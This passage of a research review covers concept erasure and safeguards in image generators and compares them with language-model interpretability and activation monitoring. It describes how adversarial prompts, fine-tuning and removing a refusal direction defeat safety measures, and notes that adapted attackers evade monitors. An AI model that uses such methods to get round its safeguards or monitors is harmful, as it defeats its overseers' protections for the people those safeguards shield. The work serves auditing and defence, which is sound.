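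Human judgments were more favorable. For the same pair, three raters examined 20 images made with the concept signal and 20 made with the random one. The majority recognized a cat in 12 images from the first group and 2 from the second. Ten images in the first group also matched the rest of the prompt, compared with one in the second. The signal can therefore restore recognizable cats for this pair, not just patches of fur, but the sample is small.

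The result on a newer model is much weaker. After Shi and colleagues erased the English springer, a dog breed, from FLUX.1-schnell, a detector found it in 11 of 48 images with the concept signal, 8 with the random signal and 6 with neither. The average detector score was somewhat higher with the concept signal than with the random one, so there may be a small effect. But a difference of three images, for one concept and one erasure method, is little evidence that the findings from Stable Diffusion 1.4 carry over to diffusion transformers.

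A more basic objection is that the signal comes from a model that can draw cats, so a cat in the edited model's image may come from the signal and not from what the erasure left behind. Shi and colleagues found that an early version of the cat signal could add cats when the prompt asked for something else. On prompts for dogs, a detector found a cat in 29 of 40 images, compared with 3 of 40 for a random signal, and only 20 of the images made with the cat signal showed the requested dog. On prompts for trucks, cats appeared in 5 of 40 images.

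The audit is still useful, because a signal has to pass through the edited network to become a picture. If later layers turn it into a cat with eyes, legs and a plausible pose, they have probably kept much of what is needed to draw one. If they produce only a furry texture, that could have come from the signal alone. An ideal control would give the same signal to a model trained without images of cats, but a separately trained model would probably represent concepts differently, so the signal might not represent a cat there. Shi and colleagues therefore leave open how much knowledge of the concept remains after erasure.

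### Adversarial prompts against sparse autoencoder methods

Methods that suppress SAE features during generation leave the model's weights unchanged, so by design they avoid a concept rather than erase it. The main question is whether the suppression holds when a user searches for prompts that defeat it. Cassano and colleagues tested this on the objects in UnlearnCanvas, and the table gives the unlearning accuracy.

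| Method | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 83.7% | 34.2% |
| SAeUron's features with patch replacement | 84.6% | 28.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 97.6% | 57.5% |
| SAEmnesia's features with patch replacement | 91.1% | 56.2% |

Under attack, the classifier recognized the object in about two thirds of SAeUron's images and more than two fifths of SAEmnesia's. Patch replacement gave much cleaner pictures in ordinary use, but it did not make either method more resistant to attack, and with SAeUron's features it did slightly worse.

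SAEmnesia kept a clear advantage after the attack, so labeled features may help. But 57.5% is too low for an operator who expects determined users. These figures can't be compared directly with the attack results for AEGIS and other weight edits, because those tests concerned nudity and used different prompts.

### Erasure built to withstand fine-tuning

Even light fine-tuning on harmless images can bring an erased concept back. This matters for any company that releases weights, because customers who adapt a model to their own subjects and styles may undo a safeguard without meaning to.

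People who fine-tune a model on harmless data may bring back a removed concept without noticing. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) applied each of 11 safety methods to Stable Diffusion 1.5, then fine-tuned the model on harmless data. Harmful content returned for many of the methods, even though image quality, as measured by FID, improved in every case and the match between images and prompts improved or stayed the same. RECE and UCE held up best, while AdvUnlearn came second to last, although it trains specifically against adversarial prompts.

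The benchmark's robustness scores need caution. Its formula is

$$R = \frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in a harmfulness score that runs from 0 to 100. No change should give 0.5. SalUn's harmfulness before fine-tuning was only 0.2, so it could not fall by more than that, and $R$ could not exceed about 0.55. The paper reports 0.726. The scores evidently don't follow the published formula, so even the ranking is tentative.

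Several teams have tried to make erasure last. An early attempt was *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2024), which argued that a model relearns nudity easily because it retains related harmless concepts, such as skin. Its method simulates later fine-tuning while erasing the concept, so that teaching the model nudity again also damages its knowledge of skin. *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ResAlign. During erasure, ResAlign also accounts for later fine-tuning, but it is meant to survive harmless fine-tuning too.

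*Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, November 2026) presents SHACE, a method based on the finding that fine-tuning leaves some attention heads almost unchanged. In erased models, the outputs of these stable heads moved back toward those of the original model more readily than other heads' outputs did. SHACE therefore leaves the 30 most stable cross-attention heads unchanged and erases the concept by modifying the remaining weights.

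The main test erased the concept of guns and then applied three common kinds of fine-tuning, all on material unrelated to guns. The table shows how often adversarial prompts produced a gun before fine-tuning, and the highest rate after any of the three kinds.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | Highest rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not | 64% | 70% |
| SPM | 60% | 68% |
| ESD | 20% | 60% |
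| UCE | 36% | 56% |
| ResAlign | 36% | 56% |
| Co-Erasing | 10% | 48% |
| SHACE | 10% | 22% |

Co-Erasing shows why a test before release is not enough, because it started level with SHACE but ended at more than twice SHACE's rate. SHACE also held up under two kinds of fine-tuning that were not used to choose its heads, with rates of 18% and 20%.

It is less clear that the choice of stable heads explains the result. With no heads protected, the success rate rose by 40 percentage points after one kind of fine-tuning, from 4% to 44%. It rose by 6 points when the team protected the 30 most stable heads, 8 points with 30 random heads, and 10 points with the 30 least stable. Restricting the edit at all may therefore account for most of the added durability. Choosing stable heads did make the initial erasure much more effective, with a success rate of 10% before fine-tuning, compared with 34% for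 random heads.

Another option is to harden a model after erasure. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Aladawi, Alam and Karray, 2026) does this with about six minutes of extra training, compared with about two hours for the method from Gao and colleagues. The extra training avoids changes that would affect a set of visually similar concepts, such as pearls and eggs when the erased concept is a golf ball.

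The results depended on the concept and on the original edit. After ESD-u erased Van Gogh's style, fine-tuning brought it back in up to 71.4% of images, according to a classifier. Hardening lowered that peak to 28.6%. Aladawi and colleagues call this complete protection, but only because they set the threshold for a return at 30%. For golf balls, hardening delayed the return after ESD-u but made no difference after ESD-x. It also didn't help after UCE, which had failed to erase golf balls. These golf-ball results contradict the paper's claim that hardening ensures later fine-tuning can't undo the erasure. Receler kept both concepts below the threshold without hardening.

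*Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) proposes the simpler method of keeping the safeguard in a separate LoRA adapter, removing it before fine-tuning and reattaching it afterwards. This keeps the training from altering the safeguard, but someone has to put the adapter back. The method suits a company that sells fine-tuning as a service and keeps the weights, but it offers no protection once users have the weights themselves.

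None of this work prevents someone from deliberately teaching the model the concept again. Li and colleagues say that SHACE and other methods that edit weights offer no general guarantee against this. The detailed results for SHACE and for hardening come from U-Nets, so they provide little evidence of how long an erasure would last in FLUX.

### What a passed or failed audit proves

A model passes an audit if the removed concept does not return, but a pass supports a claim only about the inputs, settings and number of attempts tested. Shi and colleagues write that a negative result is "never a certificate that the concept is gone". *Unlearning at the Starting Line* (2026) describes concepts that seem erased with some starting noises but return with others, even with the same prompt. In one version of the test, SAE-Audit never restored Van Gogh's style after removal with ESD-x, but a stronger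 attack with access to reference images restored it in every test image.

Passing one kind of test does not predict passing another. ESD-u resisted optimized text inputs better than ESD-x did, which suggested that it had come closer to destroying the concept. Yet harmless fine-tuning brought back Van Gogh's style in ESD-u but not in ESD-x. Evaluators should therefore test each kind of access that users will have and report the results separately.

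A failed audit is firmer evidence than a passed one, but what it proves depends on what the test supplied. If guns return after fine-tuning on pictures that contain none, those pictures can't have taught the model to draw them, so the knowledge must have survived the erasure. If a cat returns because the auditor supplied a cat signal or a half-drawn cat, the model can still use that help, but the auditor may have supplied some of the information needed to draw the cat. To claim more, the evaluator also needs to check prompts that don't ask for the concept, in addition to using the usual random control and human judges.

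The erasure may be good enough for a hosted model if the concept returns only when someone changes the model's activations, but not if it returns through written prompts. A company that releases the weights has to count both as failures.

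## Choosing between internal interventions, filters and training-data removal

An operator can keep an image generator from showing nudity or weapons without modifying its internals. The usual safeguards are filtering requests, filtering finished images, and removing unwanted material from the training data. An internal method is worth adding only if it stops images that these safeguards miss or works where they can't.

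### What each safeguard covers and costs

A prompt filter works before generation, so a refused request uses almost no computation. But harmless words can produce a harmful picture, and a list of forbidden keywords can't prevent that. A language model can judge what a request means instead of matching words, but it takes longer. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, OpenAI can update the policy for its reasoning-based moderator faster than it could retrain a classifier, but the reasoning needs more computation and time.

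An output classifier checks the generated image, so its decision doesn't depend on how the prompt is worded. However, every blocked image still uses the compute of a full generation, and the service will show any harmful images the classifier misses and withhold any harmless ones it wrongly flags.

| Safeguard | What it examines or changes | Main costs | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | The request, including uploaded pictures | A check on every request, and some harmless requests refused | Whoever runs the model |
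| Output classifier | The finished picture | A check on every picture, and wasted generations | Whoever runs the model |
| Training-data removal | The images the model learns from | Screening the whole collection, and retraining if the policy changes | Nobody directly, but further training can add the concept |
| Monitoring or steering activations | The computation during generation | About 2% more time per image for SAeUron and 41% for attention head vectors | Whoever runs the model |
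| Weight editing | The trained model | Extra computation before release, and damage to other concepts | Nobody directly, but further training can undo it |

Anyone who downloads a model runs it, so only data removal and weight editing remain in place in a downloaded copy.

### What developers report using

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes several layers of checks. A language model first decides whether a request breaks the company's policy. A second model, trained to reason about pictures and text, then checks all of the image generator's inputs and outputs. OpenAI also uses classifiers to reduce explicit material in the training data.

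The company tested the whole system with prompts written to produce forbidden images. The table shows some of the results for one of the two released models.

| Category | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
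| All categories | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

For sexual content, the blocks did nearly all the work. In the other categories shown, most prompts simply led to a safe picture.

The low failure rate for sexual content is less certain than it looks. The percentages are consistent with a test of 193 prompts in which the system showed one unsafe image, a result compatible with a true failure rate of almost 3%. The prompts were also a fixed set, whereas real users can keep trying new wordings. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, notes that people can get around the prompt blocks at both OpenAI and Google. OpenAI also does not report how often the system refuses harmless requests, so readers cannot judge how much this level of safety inconveniences ordinary users.

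Black Forest Labs, which releases the weights of many FLUX models, can't depend on such checks. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes safeguards at four stages:

1. Before training, the company filters out several kinds of nude and pornographic images, along with known child sexual abuse material.
2. After training, it fine-tunes the model in several rounds to suppress certain concepts.
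3. At release, it supplies filters, and the licenses for its most capable open models require people to use them.
4. Afterwards, it looks for misuse and sends takedown requests.

The second stage is concept erasure in the broad sense. The company hired the testing firm Cinder to try about 3,800 prompts aimed at non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, with people judging the results. The company reports that the fine-tuning reduced violations by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the models, and that the released models had less than a tenth as many violations as other popular open models. But it gave violation rates only relative to the worst model tested, so the actual rates are unknown. It also says the evaluation could not directly measure whether the safeguards still work after further fine-tuning or with added adapters, which is the main question for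 a downloadable model.

Other developers give less detail. McDowell (2026) writes in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that the video company Runway considers child safety at every level, from model development to what users generate. In *black forest labs / flux.2-klein-4b*, NVIDIA advises users of that FLUX model to add their own content filters, abuse monitoring and access controls.

Neither OpenAI nor Black Forest Labs reports in these documents using interpretability methods, such as monitoring activations, training sparse autoencoders or searching for the layers that carry a concept. Two companies are a small sample, and companies don't disclose everything they do. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also now lists a card for a successor, ChatGPT Images 2.6, so the company's practice may have changed since September. Still, these disclosures offer no evidence that the methods in the preceding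 sections have reached commercial products.

### Why clean training data is not enough

A model can combine permitted things into a forbidden picture. Suppose a children's publisher forbids cartoon animals drinking beer and removes every such picture from its training data. The model still learns what cartoon animals and glasses of beer look like, and it can probably put them together. Image models often combine things this way, for example by putting a horse in a living room. The publisher could remove all pictures of beer instead, but then the model couldn't draw an ordinary pub.

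Black Forest Labs names this risk, and some of Cinder's prompts were meant to combine permitted features into a forbidden image. The company published only combined results for all types of prompt, so its report doesn't show how often these combinations worked. The results suggest that filtering the data was not enough by itself, since many violations remained for fine-tuning to remove. Some of those violations may have come from combinations, and others from images the filter missed.

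For lawful content, the tests by Wei and colleagues give partial evidence, since the untreated model usually drew an object that the prompt described without naming. But the model had probably seen those objects in training, so the tests show how easily a description can replace a name and don't measure how often a model produces a combination it has never seen. A direct test would leave images of some harmless pairs, such as penguins with bicycles, out of the training data and count how often the model could draw them together.

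### What the law requires

Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) introduced both bans by amending the AI Act. They cover general image generators as well as "nudification" apps, which digitally undress people in photographs.

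A company that offers a system in the EU breaks the ban in either of two situations:

- It intends the system to produce the forbidden material.
- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that doesn't require significant technical modification, and the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

A user breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for companies, up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover (European Commission, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*). The higher limit normally applies, but small and medium-sized companies face the lower one (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban.

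The ban depends mainly on a model's outputs, specifically what the material shows and whether the person depicted agreed to it. A model's internals matter only in deciding whether the outcome was foreseeable, which can depend on the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities". A company could therefore offer a successful weight edit as evidence that its model can't readily produce the material, but the regulation doesn't require any particular internal method or any inspection of activations.

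Its examples of safeguards are mostly familiar, including data cleaning, refusal training, prompt guardrails, content classification and abuse detection. Internal monitoring is not among them, but the list is open-ended. To be adequate, safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the model from producing the material or sufficiently reduce the chance that it will. A company will probably have to prove this by testing the pictures its model generates, whichever safeguards it uses.

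The ban also doesn't match what most erasure research measures. It excludes cartoonish images, nude pictures of people who can't be identified, and images made with consent. NudeNet totals on I2P can include bare feet, armpits and bellies, which aren't intimate parts under the regulation, so a lower total is weak evidence of compliance. Activations can't show whether someone consented, so an operator has to collect proof of consent or block realistic intimate images of recognizable people altogether.

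For open models, much depends on what counts as a significant technical modification. Deleting a separate filter takes seconds, so a regulator could easily decide that it doesn't count. Fine-tuning a model on new images is more likely to count. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the bans and is taking comments until January 8, 2027.

Köver explains that anyone who deliberately removes the safeguards from an open model also becomes responsible for the result, which is treated as a new system. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, adds that the AI Act's usual exemption for open-source software doesn't apply to banned systems, but says it is unclear whether publishing weights alone falls under the ban.

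Two other sets of rules apply only to outputs. Jarovsky notes that generators on the EU market before August 2, 2026, must now mark their output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form. In the United States and the United Kingdom, platforms must remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours, according to *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026). The EU sets no fixed deadline for removal.

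The EU's ban on AI nudification has had little visible effect so far, though it is only days old. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU after the ban took effect. In July, the nonprofit AI Forensics tested the nine most popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, and seven of them undressed a woman on request. Stan's *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (2026) reports that only 3% of the tools AI Forensics audited had any moderation. Better erasure methods would not have helped with tools that lacked even a basic filter.

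Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse material are also rising. TechBriefly's *OpenAI releases child safety blueprint to fight AI enabled abuse* (2026) cites more than 8,000 reported instances from the Internet Watch Foundation for the first half of 2025, up 14% on the year before. Zhang and colleagues cite the same organization for a more than 260-fold increase over 2025 as a whole. The two figures must be based on different counts, so neither reliably measures the overall trend.

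### A decision guide

#### A hosted service

The operator should start with checks on requests, uploaded pictures and outputs. They work with any model, and the operator can update them without retraining it. An internal monitor is useful if it catches images that these checks miss. If the request check misses 20% of harmful attempts, the output check misses 5%, and the two fail independently, 1% get through. A monitor that misses 30% would reduce this to 0.3% if its failures were also independent, but it would add nothing if it missed every harmful image that the output check misses. The operator should test the monitor on images that got past the other checks, and count how many harmless images it stops.

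A monitor can also save computation. If it detects a weapon at step 6 of 28, stopping there avoids 79% of the denoising. Stopping is usually safer than steering because the operator can refuse the request instead of showing a damaged picture. Steering makes more sense when a changed picture would still be useful, such as when a user asks for a protected artistic style.

#### A release of open weights

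The company should filter the training data and then edit the weights, because users can remove everything else. The edit should go beyond the text encoder, which users can replace. The company should still supply filters for customers who want them, but leave them off when it tests the model. The test should include popular adapters and several kinds of harmless fine-tuning.

The company has to settle these questions before release because, as Black Forest Labs points out, nobody can fully withdraw the copies of an open model if someone later finds a weakness. If the concept returns too easily in testing, the company can offer the model only through its own servers.

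#### An outside auditor

An auditor who can only send prompts to a hosted service can measure how often harmful pictures get through, but can't tell which safeguard stopped the rest, so they should ask the operator for results with each safeguard switched off in turn. An auditor who has the weights can also fine-tune the model and try to restore the concept through the model's activations.

Auditors should use lawful test concepts wherever possible. The EU regulation allows for legitimate testing of compliance with the ban on child sexual abuse material, but only where national law provides a defense, so auditors need legal advice before they start.

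Claims about training data are the hardest to check. Black Forest Labs (2026) reports more than a billion training images in its summary for FLUX 3 and describes its datasets as "safety-filtered". For the earlier FLUX.2, the European Open Source AI Index found no list of data sources and no training code. An auditor without access to the data can test a filtering claim only indirectly, by turning off every removable safeguard and checking what the model generates.

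## How the results compare with interpretability in language models

Google already monitors activations in its language model Gemini (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). OpenAI and Black Forest Labs report nothing similar for their image generators. In both fields, though, researchers can detect many concepts reliably but have more trouble controlling them, and strong interventions often have harmful side effects.

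| | Language models | Image models | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept | Simple classifiers work well, but harm is hard to label | Features and attention outputs locate visible concepts | Both do well, and image results are easier to check |
| Controlling it | One direction can switch refusal on or off, but prompting usually beats steering | Steering removes most detectable nudity and can beat a negative prompt | They differ, because image models usually have no refusal to switch on |
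| Side effects | Strong steering harms arithmetic and factual recall | Strong steering causes artifacts and damages similar concepts | Both have the problem, and language models have better tests for it |
| Persistence after further training | The main steering benchmarks don't test it | Harmless fine-tuning often brings concepts back | No fair ranking is possible |
| Use in deployed systems | Google runs activation monitors in Gemini | Two major developers report no use | Image models lag |

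### Detecting a concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for detecting concepts in two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and for steering the models toward those concepts. It uses 500 concepts for each of four layers. The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher value than a text without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

The steering test measured how well each method could bring a concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

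| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA adapter | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labeled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The SAE's poor detection score came largely from the labels on its features. When Wu and colleagues used labeled texts to choose the feature, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Labeled data also helped in image models, as with the nudity feature in SANA-Sprint.

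However, a classifier that only counted words, with no access to the model's activations, scored 0.914. The benchmark is therefore a poor test of whether activations reveal anything the text doesn't. Image researchers face the same difficulty at the first denoising step, when a detector can only be picking up the words of the prompt.

SAE features can also have unexpected gaps. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 200 language-model SAEs on eight measures, and simpler methods beat the SAEs on several tasks. One measure covers feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to respond to some inputs because a more specific feature responds instead. For example, a feature for words starting with S might miss an arbitrary 5% of them. A nudity feature with a similar gap could pass a small test and still miss one kind of picture every time.

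Image researchers have an advantage over language researchers because many of their concepts have a visible position. They can lay a feature's map over the finished picture and see whether it covers a rifle, for example. Harm in a conversation is harder to mark, since the same request to scan a network may come from a defender or an attacker. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) prepared training data for a cyberattack monitor by having a language model divide conversations into chunks and answer a series of policy questions about each one. If the possible answers led to different verdicts, they left the chunk unlabeled. An image team would have similar trouble labeling hate or harassment, which depend on context and have no visible position in the picture.

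### The refusal direction

The best-known result on controlling a language model concerns refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) extracted one difference-of-means vector for each of several chat models. They removed this direction from the activations at every layer and token, as CASteer removes a concept's direction in an image model at a strength of 1. Before the removal, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Afterward, they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions.

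Later work has complicated this picture. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found regions of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions in every model tested. According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal, and found that some adversarial prompts suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

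Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed directions for 11 types of refusal and related behavior, such as declining a crime-related request or asking for missing information. Two directions typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal.

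Removing a direction was more selective than adding one. Without the safety direction, the models rarely refused harmful requests, but they still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. So the original finding holds up well as a way to control refusal, but less well as a complete account of how it works.

Developers train chat models to decline requests, so steering can trigger a refusal that the model has already learned. An image model usually has no equivalent response to strengthen. At OpenAI, a separate language model decides whether to refuse an image request. A diffusion model has to draw something at every position in the picture, so if an operator suppresses a rifle, the model still has to fill the space in the soldier's hands. This is why UCE needs a replacement concept, and why patch replacement copies activations from elsewhere in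 the image.

Image generators also differ from chat models in having a separate text encoder. A chat model uses the same network to process the request and generate the answer, so one change to its activations can affect both. In an image generator, the denoising network can still add a concept after the operator has suppressed it in the encoder.

### Steering toward or away from other concepts

In AxBench, steering along a difference of means scored 0.239, and steering with SAE features scored lower. Asking the model to include the concept scored 0.894.

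Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that this result was unfair to SAEs. They relabeled the features of Gemma-2-9B's SAEs using posts from the Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They gave a feature a tag if it was often active in posts with that tag and rarely in others. With the new labels, SAE steering on topics from several forums worked about as well as AxBench's LoRA adapter, though still not as well as prompting.

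The rebuttal is only partial. The team kept the 50 best matches between features and tags, so the result shows that some SAE features steer well, but it doesn't show that an operator will find one for a particular concept. Prompting also scored higher on the new topics than on the old ones, which suggests the new topics were easier. Still, a feature's label clearly matters a good deal.

Labels have helped in image models too. SAEmnesia used them to tie each object to one feature. In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller experiment on the text embeddings of Stable Diffusion 3.5. They gave each concept, such as "blond hair" or "gun", its own block of numbers and trained a decoder to rebuild 1,500 prompt embeddings from these blocks. Swapping the blocks for brown and blond hair changed the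 hair color in every image they inspected, more than 50 in total. Some swaps also changed other parts of the picture, and the team judged the results by eye.

Prompting is a weaker alternative to these methods in image models than in language models. Suppressing SAE features in the text encoder removed slightly more nudity than a negative prompt did, and ESD was much better than a negative prompt at removing artists' styles. One reason may be that chat models, as Jørgensen and Hansen point out, are extensively trained to follow instructions, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 is not.

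SAE methods can also compete with retraining, at least on objects. Cassano and colleagues combined patch replacement with G-SAE and scored an average of 95.3 on UnlearnCanvas, slightly above SalUn's 94.3. The combination also removed the target more often than SalUn did, which is more useful for safety. AxBench's conclusion that simple baselines outperform SAEs therefore doesn't hold for image models in general. But this SAE had labels for the concepts it removed, and the team used its features only to find the object.

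### Side effects

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small language model, safer by strengthening one feature linked to refusal. They found the feature by checking which features were active when the model declined to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. They then held its strength at 10 or 12 for every prompt.

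The first two columns of results show how many unsafe and safe prompts from the WildGuard set the model refused. The last two show its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Method | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
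| Feature held at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature held at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

The stronger setting made the model refuse almost every unsafe prompt, but also two thirds of the safe ones. More surprisingly, its accuracy in mathematics fell by more than half. The model answered these questions wrongly rather than refusing them, and on MMLU it chose option C far more often than any other.

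Refusal itself probably did not cause the drop in accuracy, because strengthening a feature for Western philosophy instead lowered accuracy by a similar or greater amount. For example, one steered answer named Alan Turing as the creator of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

On average, a plain safety instruction worked slightly better than steering against attacks spread over several messages. These attacks succeeded 55.9% of the time on the unmodified model, 32.6% with the feature held at 12, and 29.4% with the instruction. The instruction also left exam scores almost unchanged, but it increased refusals on WildGuard less than steering did.

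The damage seems more local in image models than in language models, partly because many image methods act only where they detect the concept. SAeUron barely changed the FID on ordinary captions, even though more than half of its images had artifacts when it removed objects. In a language model, O'Brien and colleagues changed the activations for every prompt. They suggest steering only when a separate classifier is unsure about a prompt, which would make their method more like the usual ones for image models.

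Image researchers may also be overlooking some of the damage that erasure causes. MMLU and GSM8K test specific abilities, so a loss of arithmetic is easy to see. FID and average CLIP scores would probably not show that a model could no longer draw the right number of objects or place one behind another. Erasure researchers should test such abilities separately.

### Why a good detector can be a poor control

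In AxBench's tests on language models, a linear probe and difference of means detected concepts equally well, but difference of means steered more than twice as well. In image models, SAE features located objects reliably but caused artifacts in 43% to 61% of images when researchers used them for suppression. In both cases, good detection did not ensure good control of the output, but the two failures share only some of the same causes.

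In both fields, one likely cause of poor control is that most detectors aren't trained for it. A probe is trained to classify correctly, regardless of how its direction affects the output. ReFT-r1 trains a single direction for both detection and steering, and it detected concepts as well as the probe while steering more than five times as well. SAeUron also chooses features by when they are active, and in FLUX, choosing features by their traced effect destroyed fewer objects.

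Some evidence contradicts this explanation. Jørgensen and Hansen selected features partly by checking whether each one affected the model's output, but leaving out that check made only a modest difference. A feature with an accurate label may therefore steer well even if nobody selected it for its effects.

Another possible shared cause is steering too strongly. Cassano and colleagues showed that suppression moved many activations outside their normal range. In AxBench, stronger steering made answers follow the instruction less well with every method, including those that don't use an SAE. This fits the explanation, but O'Brien and colleagues did not investigate what caused the damage in Phi-3 Mini. One could test this directly by measuring how far each setting pushes the activations out of range and checking whether accuracy falls correspondingly.

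Negative feature strengths are more specific to erasure. An SAE's features are either inactive or positive during training, so methods such as SAeUron, which make them strongly negative, give the decoder inputs it wasn't trained on. AxBench and O'Brien and colleagues mainly tested adding a concept or strengthening a feature instead. Cassano and colleagues cite a language model study by Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), which found that useful steering vectors need negative feature strengths that an SAE can't represent.

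Erasure may need such large negative values because the features capture only part of a concept. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues set the chosen features to zero as a strict test, because this removes a concept completely only if those features contain all of it. If an image method needs −20 rather than zero, part of the concept is probably stored elsewhere. SAEmnesia's results fit this explanation, since concentrating each object in one feature allowed much smaller multipliers.

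The closest comparison would use SAEBench's unlearning test, which sets biology features to negative values whenever they are active, then tests the language model on biology and other subjects. Researchers could add a check for garbled text, the nearest equivalent of a visual artifact. Researchers have also found curved concept paths in FLUX, and such curves could cause further problems for straight-line steering in both image and language models.

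### Persistence after further training

The results so far don't show which field's interventions last longer. Several image studies train the model further after an intervention and often find that the erased concept returns, but neither AxBench nor SAEBench includes this test. Wu and colleagues do list continued training as one way to get around safeguards that rely on fine-tuning.

A user with the weights may not even need to retrain a model to disable refusal. Arditi and colleagues did so with a single vector, the refusal direction, and no training. The models then gave unsafe answers, so the knowledge needed to answer harmful requests was evidently still in them.

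This resembles avoidance in image models, where an edit redirects the prompt but leaves the model able to draw the concept. But refusal training is meant to change how a chat model responds, not to remove knowledge. Concept erasure is often claimed to remove the concept itself, so it is a more serious failure when the concept returns.

Fine-tuning can also change the activations a monitor reads, so an operator should retest the monitor whenever the model changes. When Prakash and colleagues moved a steering direction from a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the original model, they first trained a small network to translate between the two sets of activations. They showed only example images, so it is unproven that the translation was necessary.

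### Use in deployed systems

Kramár and colleagues tested probes that read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the monitors now running in public versions of Gemini. Running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model check the request, because Gemini has already computed the activations.

In the best arrangement, the probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8% of requests to a language model. This combination had a lower error rate than either method alone, although the margin of error was wide. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones until the team redesigned them. Even the redesigned probes did not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapted their prompts.

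Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI built a monitor that reads the activations of Beam, a language model with 501 billion parameters. The monitor has about 350,000 parameters and updates its score at every token, so it can flag an answer before it is finished. When set to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless conversations, it caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text.

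When Alfano and colleagues replayed a set of earlier attacks on Beam, the monitor reduced the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. Those attackers had adapted to Beam but not to the new monitor, so attackers who know about it could succeed more often. The team built the monitor into two common programs for running language models. With one extra graphics card, it reduced output speed by 0.6% at 64 simultaneous users.

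Activation oracles are better suited to investigating a model than to checking every request. An oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. For example, an auditor could ask whether a model has a hidden trigger, and the oracle might answer that the model obeys harmful requests containing a certain word. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) found that their oracles matched or beat the best earlier interpretability methods on auditing tests of this kind. Yamamoto and colleagues have since adapted the idea to Stable Diffusion 3.5.

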